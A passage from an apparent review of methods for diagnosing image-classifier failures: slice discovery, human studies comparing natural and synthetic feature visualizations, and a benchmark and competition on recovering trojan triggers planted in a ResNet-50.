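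Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weaknesses. Waterbirds links types of bird to land or water backgrounds, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. MetaShift links cats to indoor scenes and dogs to outdoor ones. In MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits. The table gives precision-at-10 for models whose two stages they trained together.

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
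|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Domino came second on three of these datasets, ahead of the newer HiBug2, but its slices were less pure overall than in their top ten images. On Waterbirds, 24 per cent of all the images in its matching slices belonged to the known failing groups, compared with 76 per cent for CB-SLICE. This may be partly because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, while Domino also includes images the model got right.

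Zhang and colleagues got much better results for Domino on some of the same data, with 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, but the tests differed. Konforti and colleagues took their Waterbirds validation images from the biased training set, which contains few examples of the failing groups, and the two teams used different tasks for CelebA. On NICO++, a benchmark with more kinds of object and background, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino and 0.64 to 0.69 for GH-ESD. Domino still does well on some simple benchmarks, but its scores depend heavily on the setup, and newer methods outperform it on harder benchmarks.

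CB-SLICE needs a list of concepts that covers the cause of the failure, with labels for training, and it works only on concept bottleneck models. A developer with an ordinary classifier would have to convert it into a concept bottleneck model or train a second model, which might not make the same errors.

### Why a slice does not show the cause

A slice shows that a property and a high error rate occur together. The property need not be what causes the errors, since images that share one property usually share others too. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 60 of 100 photographs of broccoli on pizza, but in only 120 of 400 other photographs of broccoli. The pizza slice has twice the error rate, 60 per cent against 30. Now divide the same photographs by the size of the broccoli:

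| | On pizza | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Small broccoli | 56 of 80 missed (70%) | 56 of 80 missed (70%) |
| Large broccoli | 4 of 20 missed (20%) | 64 of 320 missed (20%) |

The model performs equally well on broccoli of the same size with or without pizza, but broccoli on pizza is small more often. The hypothesis "The model underperforms on broccoli on pizza" would still be correct by Johnson and colleagues' test, and it would predict errors on new photographs. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that the cheese confuses the model.

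Comparing photographs that are alike in other respects helps, but only for properties that someone has labeled. Changing only the suspected feature in an image gives stronger evidence, and copy/paste attacks try to do this.

CB-SLICE makes such changes inside the model. On Waterbirds, the model classified about 80 per cent of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain its errors. In one slice of land birds that it labelled as water birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. CB-SLICE can switch that concept on and off to show that the concept affects the label, but it can't show what in the photograph led the model to predict the wrong size.

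### Combinations that the labelled set lacks

Slice discovery can only group photographs that are already in the labelled set, and it needs several examples of the same failure to find a pattern. Suppose 1 photograph in 200 contains a cat, 1 in 1,000 contains an envelope, and the two appear independently. Then 1 in 200,000 will contain both, so a set of 50,000 photographs will probably have none. To collect the ten examples that HiBug2 requires, a developer would need about two million labelled photographs. Copy/paste attacks and web retrieval can test such combinations without that many labelled photographs.

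Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset's coverage limits every method of this kind, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that Domino could give developers a false sense of security. A clean result means only that the method found no pattern of errors in the photographs it was given.

HiBug2 also predicts error slices that the validation set may lack. It either replaces one tag in a known error slice with the most similar alternative, according to CLIP's text embeddings, or prompts a GPT model for tag combinations that are likely to cause errors. Chen and colleagues reported that performance on the predicted slices was 7.6 to 64.6 per cent lower than the models' overall performance, depending on the task and the prediction method. A developer can use these predictions to decide which photographs to collect next, but someone still has to find or take them to test whether the model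 fails.

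## Whether people understand natural examples better than synthetic ones

In slice discovery, web retrieval and copy/paste attacks, a person has to work out what a set of photographs have in common. Casper and colleagues argued that this is easier with photographs than with synthetic images. Researchers have tested this claim only for single parts of a network.

### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

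In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand the units of InceptionV1, the network that Carter and colleagues had mapped. A unit here is one filter, and its activation is the filter's average output over all positions in the image.

In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' feature visualization method. The participant then tried to choose which of two new photographs also activates the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

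Ten participants chose correctly in 92 per cent of trials with photographs as references and in 82 per cent with synthetic images. Without references they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, 23 people showed a wider gap, choosing correctly in 91 per cent of trials with photographs and 72 per cent with synthetic images. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people.

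Participants chose between two photographs, which may have given photographic references an unfair advantage over synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues replied that such explanations are meant to show how a network handles natural images. That is a fair reply for anyone diagnosing errors on photographs, but participants could still succeed by matching similar pictures. Someone shown nine photographs of dogs could pick another dog without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or lawns.

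Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another shortcut. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants' scores should have fallen to 50 per cent, but they were 60.0 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of small patches. Participants had apparently used the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. This can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because the advantage remained when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating images. With one strongly activating image as the only reference, people scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and about 65 per cent if it was synthetic.

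The advantage isn't limited to InceptionV1 either. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task online with nine networks and 84 randomly chosen units from each. With photographs, people scored about 80 per cent for every network. They scored lower with synthetic images for all seven networks tested with them, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose synthetic images were unusually helpful. People's confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost all the networks when they saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images.

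These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs are among the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing less extreme photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Even after this small change, accuracy dropped steeply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. People evidently learn what the extreme cases look like, but much less about how the unit responds to other images.

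### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

A person can recognize a similar photograph without knowing which part of it matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires knowing which part matters. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covering a different region. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants looked at nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

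Each of the five conditions had fifty participants. They were right 67 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 60 per cent of the time with none. With photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or partly blurred photographs, they were right 66 to 67 per cent of the time. The differences between the four kinds of reference were not statistically significant. A participant with no references could have scored 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible.

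So photographs lost their advantage once people had to say what in the picture matters. The online setting doesn't explain this, because when Zimmermann and colleagues reran part of the 2020 task online, they again found photographs more helpful. Synthetic images did no better, although their supporters had expected them to isolate the cause of a unit's activation.

In the blurred photographs, only the region that most affected the unit's response stayed sharp. This showed participants where to look but gave no clear benefit. One possible reason is that even a small region has a shape, a texture and a colour, and knowing where the unit responds doesn't show which of these it responds to.

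### Newer visualizations and vision transformers

Synthetic images have improved since these experiments. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of trying to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The paper uses CLIP to test whether the results are recognizable as the ImageNet classes they were meant to show. For a large vision transformer, CLIP identified the correct class for 68 per cent of the new images, 4 per cent of those from MACO, a 2023 method, and 65 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, the new images also did better than those from earlier methods, including when people described an image without hints.

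Measured by CLIP, some synthetic images are now about as recognizable as photographs. But when Görgün and colleagues measured how well people understood synthetic images, they compared them only with one another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also lacks a comparison with photographs. It describes a version of the covered-region task with MACO images on three networks, where the only comparison conditions were older synthetic images and no images at all. Colin and colleagues tested six vision transformers with 377 people, but they showed everyone photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic image together. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) introduces visualizations for a diffusion model and evaluates them by eye, on the grounds that there is still no accepted measure of human interpretability.

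The advantage of photographs may therefore have shrunk, but nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison with the newer methods. Nobody seems to have made the comparison at all for vision transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues left these models out of the synthetic part of their 2023 study because they knew of no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them.

Colin and colleagues found that some networks are harder to understand than others. They asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new photograph, and scored the clicks on a scale where 50 is chance. A vision transformer trained on ordinary labels scored 86, CLIP's image encoder about 80, and DINOv2 71. When people described the features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were among the least understandable. Someone who examines a modern image encoder may therefore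 feel sure of a wrong explanation.

### Knowing a unit is not knowing a failure

All of these experiments concern what activates one unit or feature. A developer wants to know what makes the whole model give a wrong answer, which depends on many units together. A person might understand that a unit responds to red objects without knowing that red cars push the classifier toward "fiddler crab".

The experiments also choose their photographs differently from SNAFUE. They use the photographs from a large collection that activate a unit most, whereas SNAFUE chooses patches by their similarity to synthetic ones, so its patches may have less in common with one another. Johnson and colleagues' study of slices is closer to a developer's problem, and in it even coherent sets of photographs often led people to wrong hypotheses. Asking people to name the trigger of a planted trojan is even closer to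 that problem.

### Patterns that people do not perceive

Casper and colleagues' other concern was that a synthetic patch may show coloured balls but work through something else. The best evidence that models use such hidden patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They considered a classifier with two classes, whose labels $y$ are $+1$ and $-1$. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the image $x$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

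$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as changes too small to see:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats. A measure of snout length has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label, and small changes to the pixels can lower this only to 0.5. A fine pattern in the pixels also has an average agreement of 0.6, but small changes can lower it to −0.3. Ordinary training favours whatever predicts the label, so it doesn't favour snout length over the fine pattern. An attacker can then reverse the evidence from the pattern without making a change that a person would notice.

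To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random new label, then altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network predicted that label. A person would think the resulting dataset was mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on this dataset did well on the original test photographs with their correct labels. The visible contents of the training images were unrelated to their new labels, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, or they would not have helped on the test.

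This makes the concern about synthetic patches reasonable. An optimizer that raises the confidence in "fly" uses any pattern that works, so the coloured balls could be incidental. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use features of the data. They exploit blind spots in one set of weights, which the paper calls adversarial bugs. A developer who found such a bug would learn nothing about real photographs, and the bug might disappear if they retrained the model.

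People can recognize some of these patterns, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed, from a set of options, which label a machine had given each one. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

A synthetic image can also give a false impression of how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered a network so that its feature visualizations showed pictures of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Few developers need to worry about such tampering, but the team also examined ordinary networks. If a visualization of "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs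 of cats do. But in the intermediate layers, visualizations and photographs largely activated different units.

Geirhos and colleagues still considered visualizations useful, and their result applies less directly to synthetic patches. A visualization only has to activate a unit, whereas researchers have tested the patches in real photographs and seen the label change. A real object that looks like the patch may not have the same effect, but researchers can test this directly by pasting in a photograph of the object.

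### What else a photograph contains

The experiment with relabelled images also gives a reason not to trust photographs as explanations. Its faint patterns came from ordinary data, so a natural patch can contain them too. A photograph of a traffic light might push a classifier toward "fly" through a pattern unrelated to its lamps.

SNAFUE's search could even favour photographs with hidden patterns, because it compares embeddings from the classifier's penultimate layer. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed one image until its activations at the penultimate layer of an ordinary network matched those of a second, unrelated image, but the result still looked more like the first. Two pictures can therefore have nearly the same embedding and show different things, so a photograph that matches a synthetic patch may share nothing visible with it.

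A search has far less freedom than an optimizer, though. Choosing one of 265,457 photographs amounts to about 18 yes-or-no decisions, while pixel-space optimization can adjust 30,000 separate numbers in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. A natural patch is therefore less likely to contain a strong hidden pattern, and less likely still if many different photographs of the same object work.

The bigger problem is probably that people overlook visible properties, and more photographs of the same kind don't solve it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably all show birds, along with beaks, claws, leaves and blue sky, so a person would probably say the unit detects birds. Görgün and colleagues described the same difficulty with grass, which often appears in photographs with beaks. The images of brown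 dogs on green grass that SNAFUE returned for one pair of classes were just as ambiguous.

Showing people the important region of each photograph may help them understand what a feature responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features become significantly easier to interpret when people see the most strongly activating patch and the class along with each photograph. If the patch fell on a bird, for example, people could rule out the sky behind it as what the feature responds to, but not the colour of the bird's feathers.

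### Changing one property at a time

To find out which property matters, a researcher can change one and keep the others the same. The red cars that push a classifier toward "fiddler crab" might do so because of their colour, their shape, or both. The researcher could paste in red cars, blue cars, red mugs and blue mugs of the same size and in the same places. The table gives invented success rates for the three possible explanations.

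| Patch | Only colour matters (%) | Both are necessary (%) | Either is enough (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Blue car | 5 | 5 | 38 |
| Red mug | 38 | 6 | 37 |
| Blue mug | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Comparing red cars with blue ones gives the same result whether only colour matters or both properties are necessary. If either property is enough, the blue cars work almost as well as the red ones, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that colour has no effect. The researcher therefore needs the mugs to tell the three explanations apart.

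Each property with two versions doubles the number of combinations, so five properties make 32. Pasting ten photographs of each combination into each of 50 source images would produce 16,000 composites, about as many as SNAFUE uses to screen the candidates for one pair of classes. Finding the photographs would take more effort than testing them. Recolouring a single photograph is quicker and keeps everything else the same, but the editing can leave traces.

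Nobody appears to have tested systematically which features matter in a set of natural patches. There are single examples, such as Mu and Andreas's swimming hole, where they changed only the colour of the water, and the "banana" photograph that Hendrycks and colleagues recoloured. Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 experiment comes closest to a systematic test, since its two copies of each photograph differ only in which region a square covers. It measured the activation of a unit, but the same procedure would work on a natural patch. A program could cover each part of the patch in turn and record how far the confidence in the target class falls. This would show, for example, whether the dog or the grass in a patch matters, and a researcher could then vary the colour and texture of that part alone.

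## A direct comparison: recovering implanted trojans

Covering a natural patch piece by piece can suggest which part of it fools a classifier. If the flaw is a trojan that researchers planted, they can check this explanation against the known trigger, which an ordinary flaw lacks. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (final version titled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*), Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in one ImageNet classifier, ran nine diagnostic methods on it, and asked people to identify the triggers from the resulting pictures. One of the methods, SNAFUE, uses natural patches, so the experiment compares them with several kinds of synthetic image on the same flaws.

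### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper and colleagues implanted the trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier by altering a small share of ImageNet's training images or their labels, then training the network on the whole set for two more epochs. They chose each trojan's target class at random.

| Kind of trojan | Triggers | Change to the training data | Success on validation images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
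| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted the trigger into 1 image in 3,000 and changed the label | 92 to 98 |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jelly beans, wood grain | Redrew 1 image in 3,000 in the trigger's style and changed the label | 82 to 100 |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | Changed only the labels of images that already contained the object, about 1 in 1,500 | 31 to 43 |

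The patches covered about 8 per cent of each image. Casper and colleagues varied the patches' colours, added noise and blurred the edges, so that the network would not simply learn to recognize the sharp outline of a pasted patch. For the natural-feature trojans, they changed only the images' labels. For example, they used a detector to find training photographs containing a fork and relabelled them "cicada", much as Wenger and colleagues had proposed for objects such as jeans. None of the four objects is an ImageNet class.

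Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half on one source class only. The strawberry, for instance, turned the label "red wolf" into "goose" but was meant to have no effect on other animals. To teach the network this restriction, Casper and colleagues also pasted strawberries into images of other classes without changing their labels. Together, the trojans reduced accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

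Because the triggers were known, Casper and colleagues could also test heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that matter most to the output. They gave 16 heatmap methods pictures that contained a patch trigger and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most methods had trouble beating an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time, consistently did better. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use occlusion to find which parts of a natural patch matter, though the method has known difficulties with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

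### Nine ways to picture a trigger

The other methods in the benchmark had to work without any pictures of the trigger. Casper and colleagues ran each method with the trojan's target class and, if the trojan had one, its source class. They generated 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that best met its objective.

TABOR, an existing tool for finding trojans, searches for a pattern and a mask that together make the network predict the target class. It penalizes large patterns. Its designers had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty recovering larger ones.

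Four of the methods were versions of feature visualization. Two generated images that raise the target class's score. The other two generated images for each of the ten neurons in the penultimate layer that raised this score most when their activations were doubled. In each pair, the Fourier version built the image from waves of different frequencies, and the CPPN version used a small network that computes a colour for each position.

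The remaining four methods produced patches. They were Brown and colleagues' pixel-space method, SNAFUE, and two robust feature-level adversary (RFLA) methods. RFLA-Perturb, the 2021 method, alters BigGAN's inner activations and optimizes one patch at a time. RFLA-Gen, a new variant, retrains BigGAN's weights instead, so that every random input produces another patch aimed at the target. A user can then quickly generate and screen many patches.

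Casper and colleagues then ran ten surveys with 100 different people in each, one for each of the nine methods and one that showed the pictures from all of them. For each trojan, participants saw the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The options were images, except for the natural-feature trojans, where they were words. To make the questions moderately hard, they chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning.

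### What people recognized

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualization, target class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
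| Pixel-space patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature visualization, neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualization, target class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualization, neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |

No method reached 50 per cent overall. Showing everything together gave the highest average, but its lead over RFLA-Perturb was not statistically significant.

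The averages combine very uneven results. With RFLA-Gen's pictures, everyone identified the sandwich but only 1 per cent identified the fork, compared with 98 per cent with RFLA-Perturb's. Choosing the most helpful method for each trigger in advance would have given averages of 83 per cent for patches and 95 per cent for natural features. People who saw all the pictures at once did considerably worse, presumably because they could not tell which ones to trust. For the doughnut, 86 per cent were right with RFLA-Gen's pictures alone and 45 per cent with the full set.

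Natural-feature trojans were the weakest of the three kinds, changing the label in fewer than half of the images, but the best methods recovered them more often than the other two. Trojan strength therefore can't have been the main limit on recovery. It probably helped that BigGAN generates ordinary objects and SNAFUE's pool contains photographs of them, and that participants only had to match the pictures to a word.

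No method recovered the style trojans reliably. The best result was for jelly beans, which 45 per cent of participants identified from TABOR's pictures. Casper and colleagues doubted even that result, because the pictures looked essentially like random noise, and they suspected that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. For the wood grain trojan, no participant chose the correct answer from the pictures made by either of the two CPPN versions of feature visualization. All 100 people in a survey look at the same ten pictures, so a misleading set can push the success rate well above or below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. A rate of 30 or 40 per cent on a single trojan is therefore weak evidence that a method found the trigger.

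A style trojan responds to a change across the whole picture, which a small pasted square may not reproduce, whatever it shows. This may explain why SNAFUE failed on wood grain. A lack of suitable photographs is an unlikely cause, because SNAFUE's pool includes the materials in OpenSurfaces.

Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21 per cent for any method, and they concluded that surveys of people were still the better standard.

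### Photographs against the patches that guided the search

RFLA-Perturb and SNAFUE make a natural pair for comparison, because SNAFUE starts from nearly the same synthetic patches and replaces them with photographs. If people learn more from natural features, SNAFUE should have the higher score. Instead, RFLA-Perturb did better on 10 of the 12 trojans. SNAFUE won clearly on one, the apple, where 97 per cent of participants were right compared with 61 per cent. (On the jaguar style, SNAFUE's 11 per cent also beat RFLA-Perturb's 1 per cent, but both are below chance.)

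The average gap is 9 points. Treating the 12 trojans as a random sample gives a standard error of about 6 points, so a different set of triggers might have shown no gap. For natural-feature trojans alone, the difference is about 3 points. The result doesn't support the claim that photographs are easier to understand than synthetic patches, though it doesn't prove the opposite.

The survey did not test whether a synthetic patch can look like one thing to a person but affect the network through a different feature. When the implanted trigger was a fork, for example, a participant who recognized a fork in the synthetic patch was correct.

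### Whether the triggers were in SNAFUE's pool

SNAFUE's patch results depend on whether the candidate images included the trojan triggers, which the two papers on it report differently. In 2022, Casper and colleagues listed four trigger images among the candidates. The 2023 paper drops the triggers from the list but gives the same total, and it still mentions five sources while naming only four. In a separate version of the experiment, Casper and colleagues added the patch triggers to the pool, and the search recovered only two of four. This implies that the triggers were absent from the main run, but they didn't say so.

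The difference matters because a participant might otherwise have seen the trigger itself among the ten photographs and then again among the eight options. Someone debugging a real model would rarely be shown the trigger. SNAFUE scored 67 per cent for the clownfish and 34 per cent for the smiley, but 9 per cent for the strawberry and 4 per cent for the green star, which is consistent with a search that recovered two of the four triggers.

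Other explanations fit just as well. The strawberry and the star were the two patch triggers that worked on only one source class, and RFLA-Perturb also did worse on them. ImageNet has classes for strawberries and clownfish (as "anemone fish"), so the pool contained photographs of both in any case, while photographs of green stars must be scarce. The doubt concerns only the patch trojans and doesn't affect SNAFUE's 77 per cent on natural features.

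### Four secret triggers

In 2023 and 2024, Casper and colleagues ran a competition on the same network for SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. One challenge was to produce pictures or captions that would help people beat the 49 per cent record in the survey. The other was to name the triggers of four more natural-feature trojans that the organizers had kept secret. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could use any method but had only one guess per trojan.

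Yun and colleagues set the new record with RFLA-Gen2, a version of RFLA-Gen. FEUD came second in that challenge, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. Casper and colleagues also listed the guesses for the secret trojans in their report on the competition. The table shows each target class in brackets after the trigger.

| Method | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
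|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Hieu Minh Nguyen, who entered using SNAFUE, correctly identified one of the four triggers. Missing photographs are again unlikely to explain why he missed the other three. ImageNet includes wooden spoons, several kinds of chair and flowerpots, so if he used the usual pool, it contained photographs of at least three of the triggers.

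Nguyen's wrong guesses reflect ordinary associations, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves appear beside punching bags. Even a classifier without a trojan may well lean toward "punching bag" when shown boxing gloves, and a search for photographs that produce this label doesn't favor the planted cause. Nguyen's answer may therefore be true of the network, even though the competition had to count it as wrong. It is still a poor result for someone looking for surprising flaws, because the link between boxing gloves and punching bags is easy to guess without a search.

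### How the other four methods work

Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, ran into the same problem. Their method optimizes pixels directly for the target class, constrained only by light penalties on fine noise and by random shifts and rotations of the image. Stronger constraints would give more recognizable pictures, but might also add plausible details that the network never learned. The method also rewards variety so that at least one picture might show the trigger. When they maximized the class score alone, the ordinary features of the class tended to crowd out the trojan. They therefore used an objective based on cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

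FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, has three stages. It first creates a pixel-space patch, much like Brown and colleagues', and penalizes resemblance to the target class so that ordinary class features don't dominate the patch. A CLIP model then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses both the patch and the description to produce a more realistic picture. In the code repository for *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition*, the caption for the smiley trigger is "there is a yellow object with a face on it". FEUD's pictures were the most realistic in the competition, but a wrong caption would presumably lead the diffusion model to produce a realistic picture of the wrong object.

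TextCAVs neither makes images nor searches for them. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, trained a linear map $A$ that converts CLIP embeddings into the classifier's own. They had both networks embed the same ImageNet photographs and adjusted $A$ until the converted CLIP embeddings matched the classifier's. The classifier can't embed text, so for text they trained a second map $B$ in the opposite direction and required that $B(A(t))$ come out close to the original text embedding $t$. For a concept $c$, such as "carrot", with the CLIP text embedding $t_c$, the sensitivity of class $k$ is

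$$v_c = A(t_c), \qquad S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot v_c$$

where $w_k$ are the weights that the last layer uses to calculate the score for class $k$. The second formula gives the rate at which the score rises when the embedding moves in the direction of "carrot". Because the last layer is a plain weighted sum, this rate is the same for every image, so once $A$ is trained, testing another word takes almost no computation.

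Most of the words with high sensitivity will be ordinary features of the class. To pick out the trojan automatically, Nicolson subtracted a clean ImageNet classifier's sensitivities from the trojaned network's. Suppose the trojaned network's "drum" class has sensitivities of 5.0 to "cymbal", 3.0 to "stick" and 1.5 to "carrot", and the clean network's has 4.9, 3.1 and −0.5. "Carrot" has the lowest sensitivity of the three in the trojaned network, but the largest difference, at 2.0.

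RFLA-Gen2 also uses a clean network. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains BigGAN to draw patches that make the trojaned network predict the target class without resembling that class. Yun and colleagues then considered which classes the trojaned network had begun to confuse with the target. For example, a network that has learned to label pictures of spoons "lawn mower" may also start to confuse ladles with lawn mowers, even though the clean network does not. A patch that the network labels "ladle" when shown alone is then a better clue than one it labels "tractor". They also trained the generator several times and selected the most effective patches from all the runs.

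### A clean copy and other advantages

The two methods that found every secret trigger were also the two whose descriptions include a comparison with a clean network. That comparison may account for much of their success, though it may have mattered less for Nicolson and colleagues, who presented the secret triggers as evidence for interactive use, in which a person tries out words. A developer who suspects that someone has tampered with a public model can often get a clean version. But an ordinary flaw, such as the link between red cars and fiddler crabs, developed in the original training, and no copy of the model lacks only that flaw.

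Nicolson and colleagues later tested TextCAVs on a flaw more like ordinary ones. They trained a network on a set of chest X-rays after removing all patients who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences with the highest sensitivity for lung collapse, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full set. Comparing the two networks makes the flaw much easier to see, but a developer with only the biased network should still worry, because only 2 of its 50 sentences concerned lung collapse.

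The competition compared people as well as methods. Nguyen worked alone, while Yun's team had six members. Each entry also made only four guesses. If two entrants were equally good and five correct answers were distributed at random among their eight guesses, a given entrant would get all four right 1 time in 14. The ranking is therefore suggestive at best, particularly between the methods with three correct answers and those with four.

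SNAFUE's single correct guess also contrasts with the 77 per cent in the survey. The secret triggers may have been harder to identify, but the task was also harder because participants had to name the trigger instead of choosing from a list. If ten photographs show mostly barrels and a few orange vegetables, a participant whose options include "carrot" but not "barrel" can still find the right answer, but someone naming the trigger unaided will probably write "barrel". Naming is closer to what a developer has to do, so the competition's results are more relevant than its small numbers suggest.

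### Trojans and ordinary flaws

Casper and colleagues warned that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so finding one may be much easier than real debugging. Even the natural triggers, the weakest in the benchmark, produced their target label, which was chosen at random, in about a third of cases. An untouched classifier would be very unlikely to label a third of all pictures with forks "cicada". The methods were also given the correct target class, whereas a developer with no specific suspicion would have to try all 1,000 classes.

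The benchmark also made natural-feature trojans look harder to find than they are. Casper and colleagues argued that searching a dataset can't reveal a trojan unless the dataset contains the trigger, but ImageNet's validation set contains forks and sandwiches. If these objects are as common there as among the relabelled training images, each appears in about 33 of the 50,000 validation photographs. At success rates of 31 to 43 per cent, the network would give 10 to 14 of these the target label. A developer who sorted the errors by predicted class, the simple baseline that did well in Domino's tests on correlations, would probably notice the forks among the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada". The benchmark included no slice discovery method, so it doesn't show whether generating or searching for patches was the best way to find these four trojans.

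## Whether a natural diagnosis helps to repair the model

A developer who finds forks among the photographs that a network wrongly labels "cicada" will want to stop the error. If a planted trojan causes it, the remedy is fairly clear, because the developer can correct the wrong labels that somebody put in the training data. The remedy for an ordinary flaw is less clear. Casper and colleagues complained that people find it hard to act on synthetic features, which implies that natural features should lead to more actionable diagnoses.

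A diagnosis helps to repair a model only if it predicts errors on new photographs, a change based on it reduces those errors, and the model does not get worse at other things. Suppose a developer concludes that cats make a classifier label envelopes "carton". The classifier should then make the same mistake with new cats and new envelopes, and training it on correctly labelled examples should make the mistake rarer. The developer must also check the classifier's accuracy on other images, because a classifier that never answered "carton" would avoid this mistake but get real cartons wrong.

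### Predicting errors on fresh photographs

Slice discovery has a mixed record on the first test. In Johnson and colleagues' study, more than a quarter of the hypotheses that people formed from Domino's slices were wrong. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* describes a similar check on a stronger classifier, the large vision transformer ViT-H/14, for six ImageNet classes such as "banana" and "broom". Domino and people using AdaVision each supplied five descriptions of possible failures per class. For each description, the researchers retrieved new photographs from LAION-5B and kept the first 50 that fitted it, excluding any that AdaVision's users had already seen. They counted a prediction as a failure if it named an object that was not in the picture.

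| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 failures (%) | ResNet-50 failures (%) |
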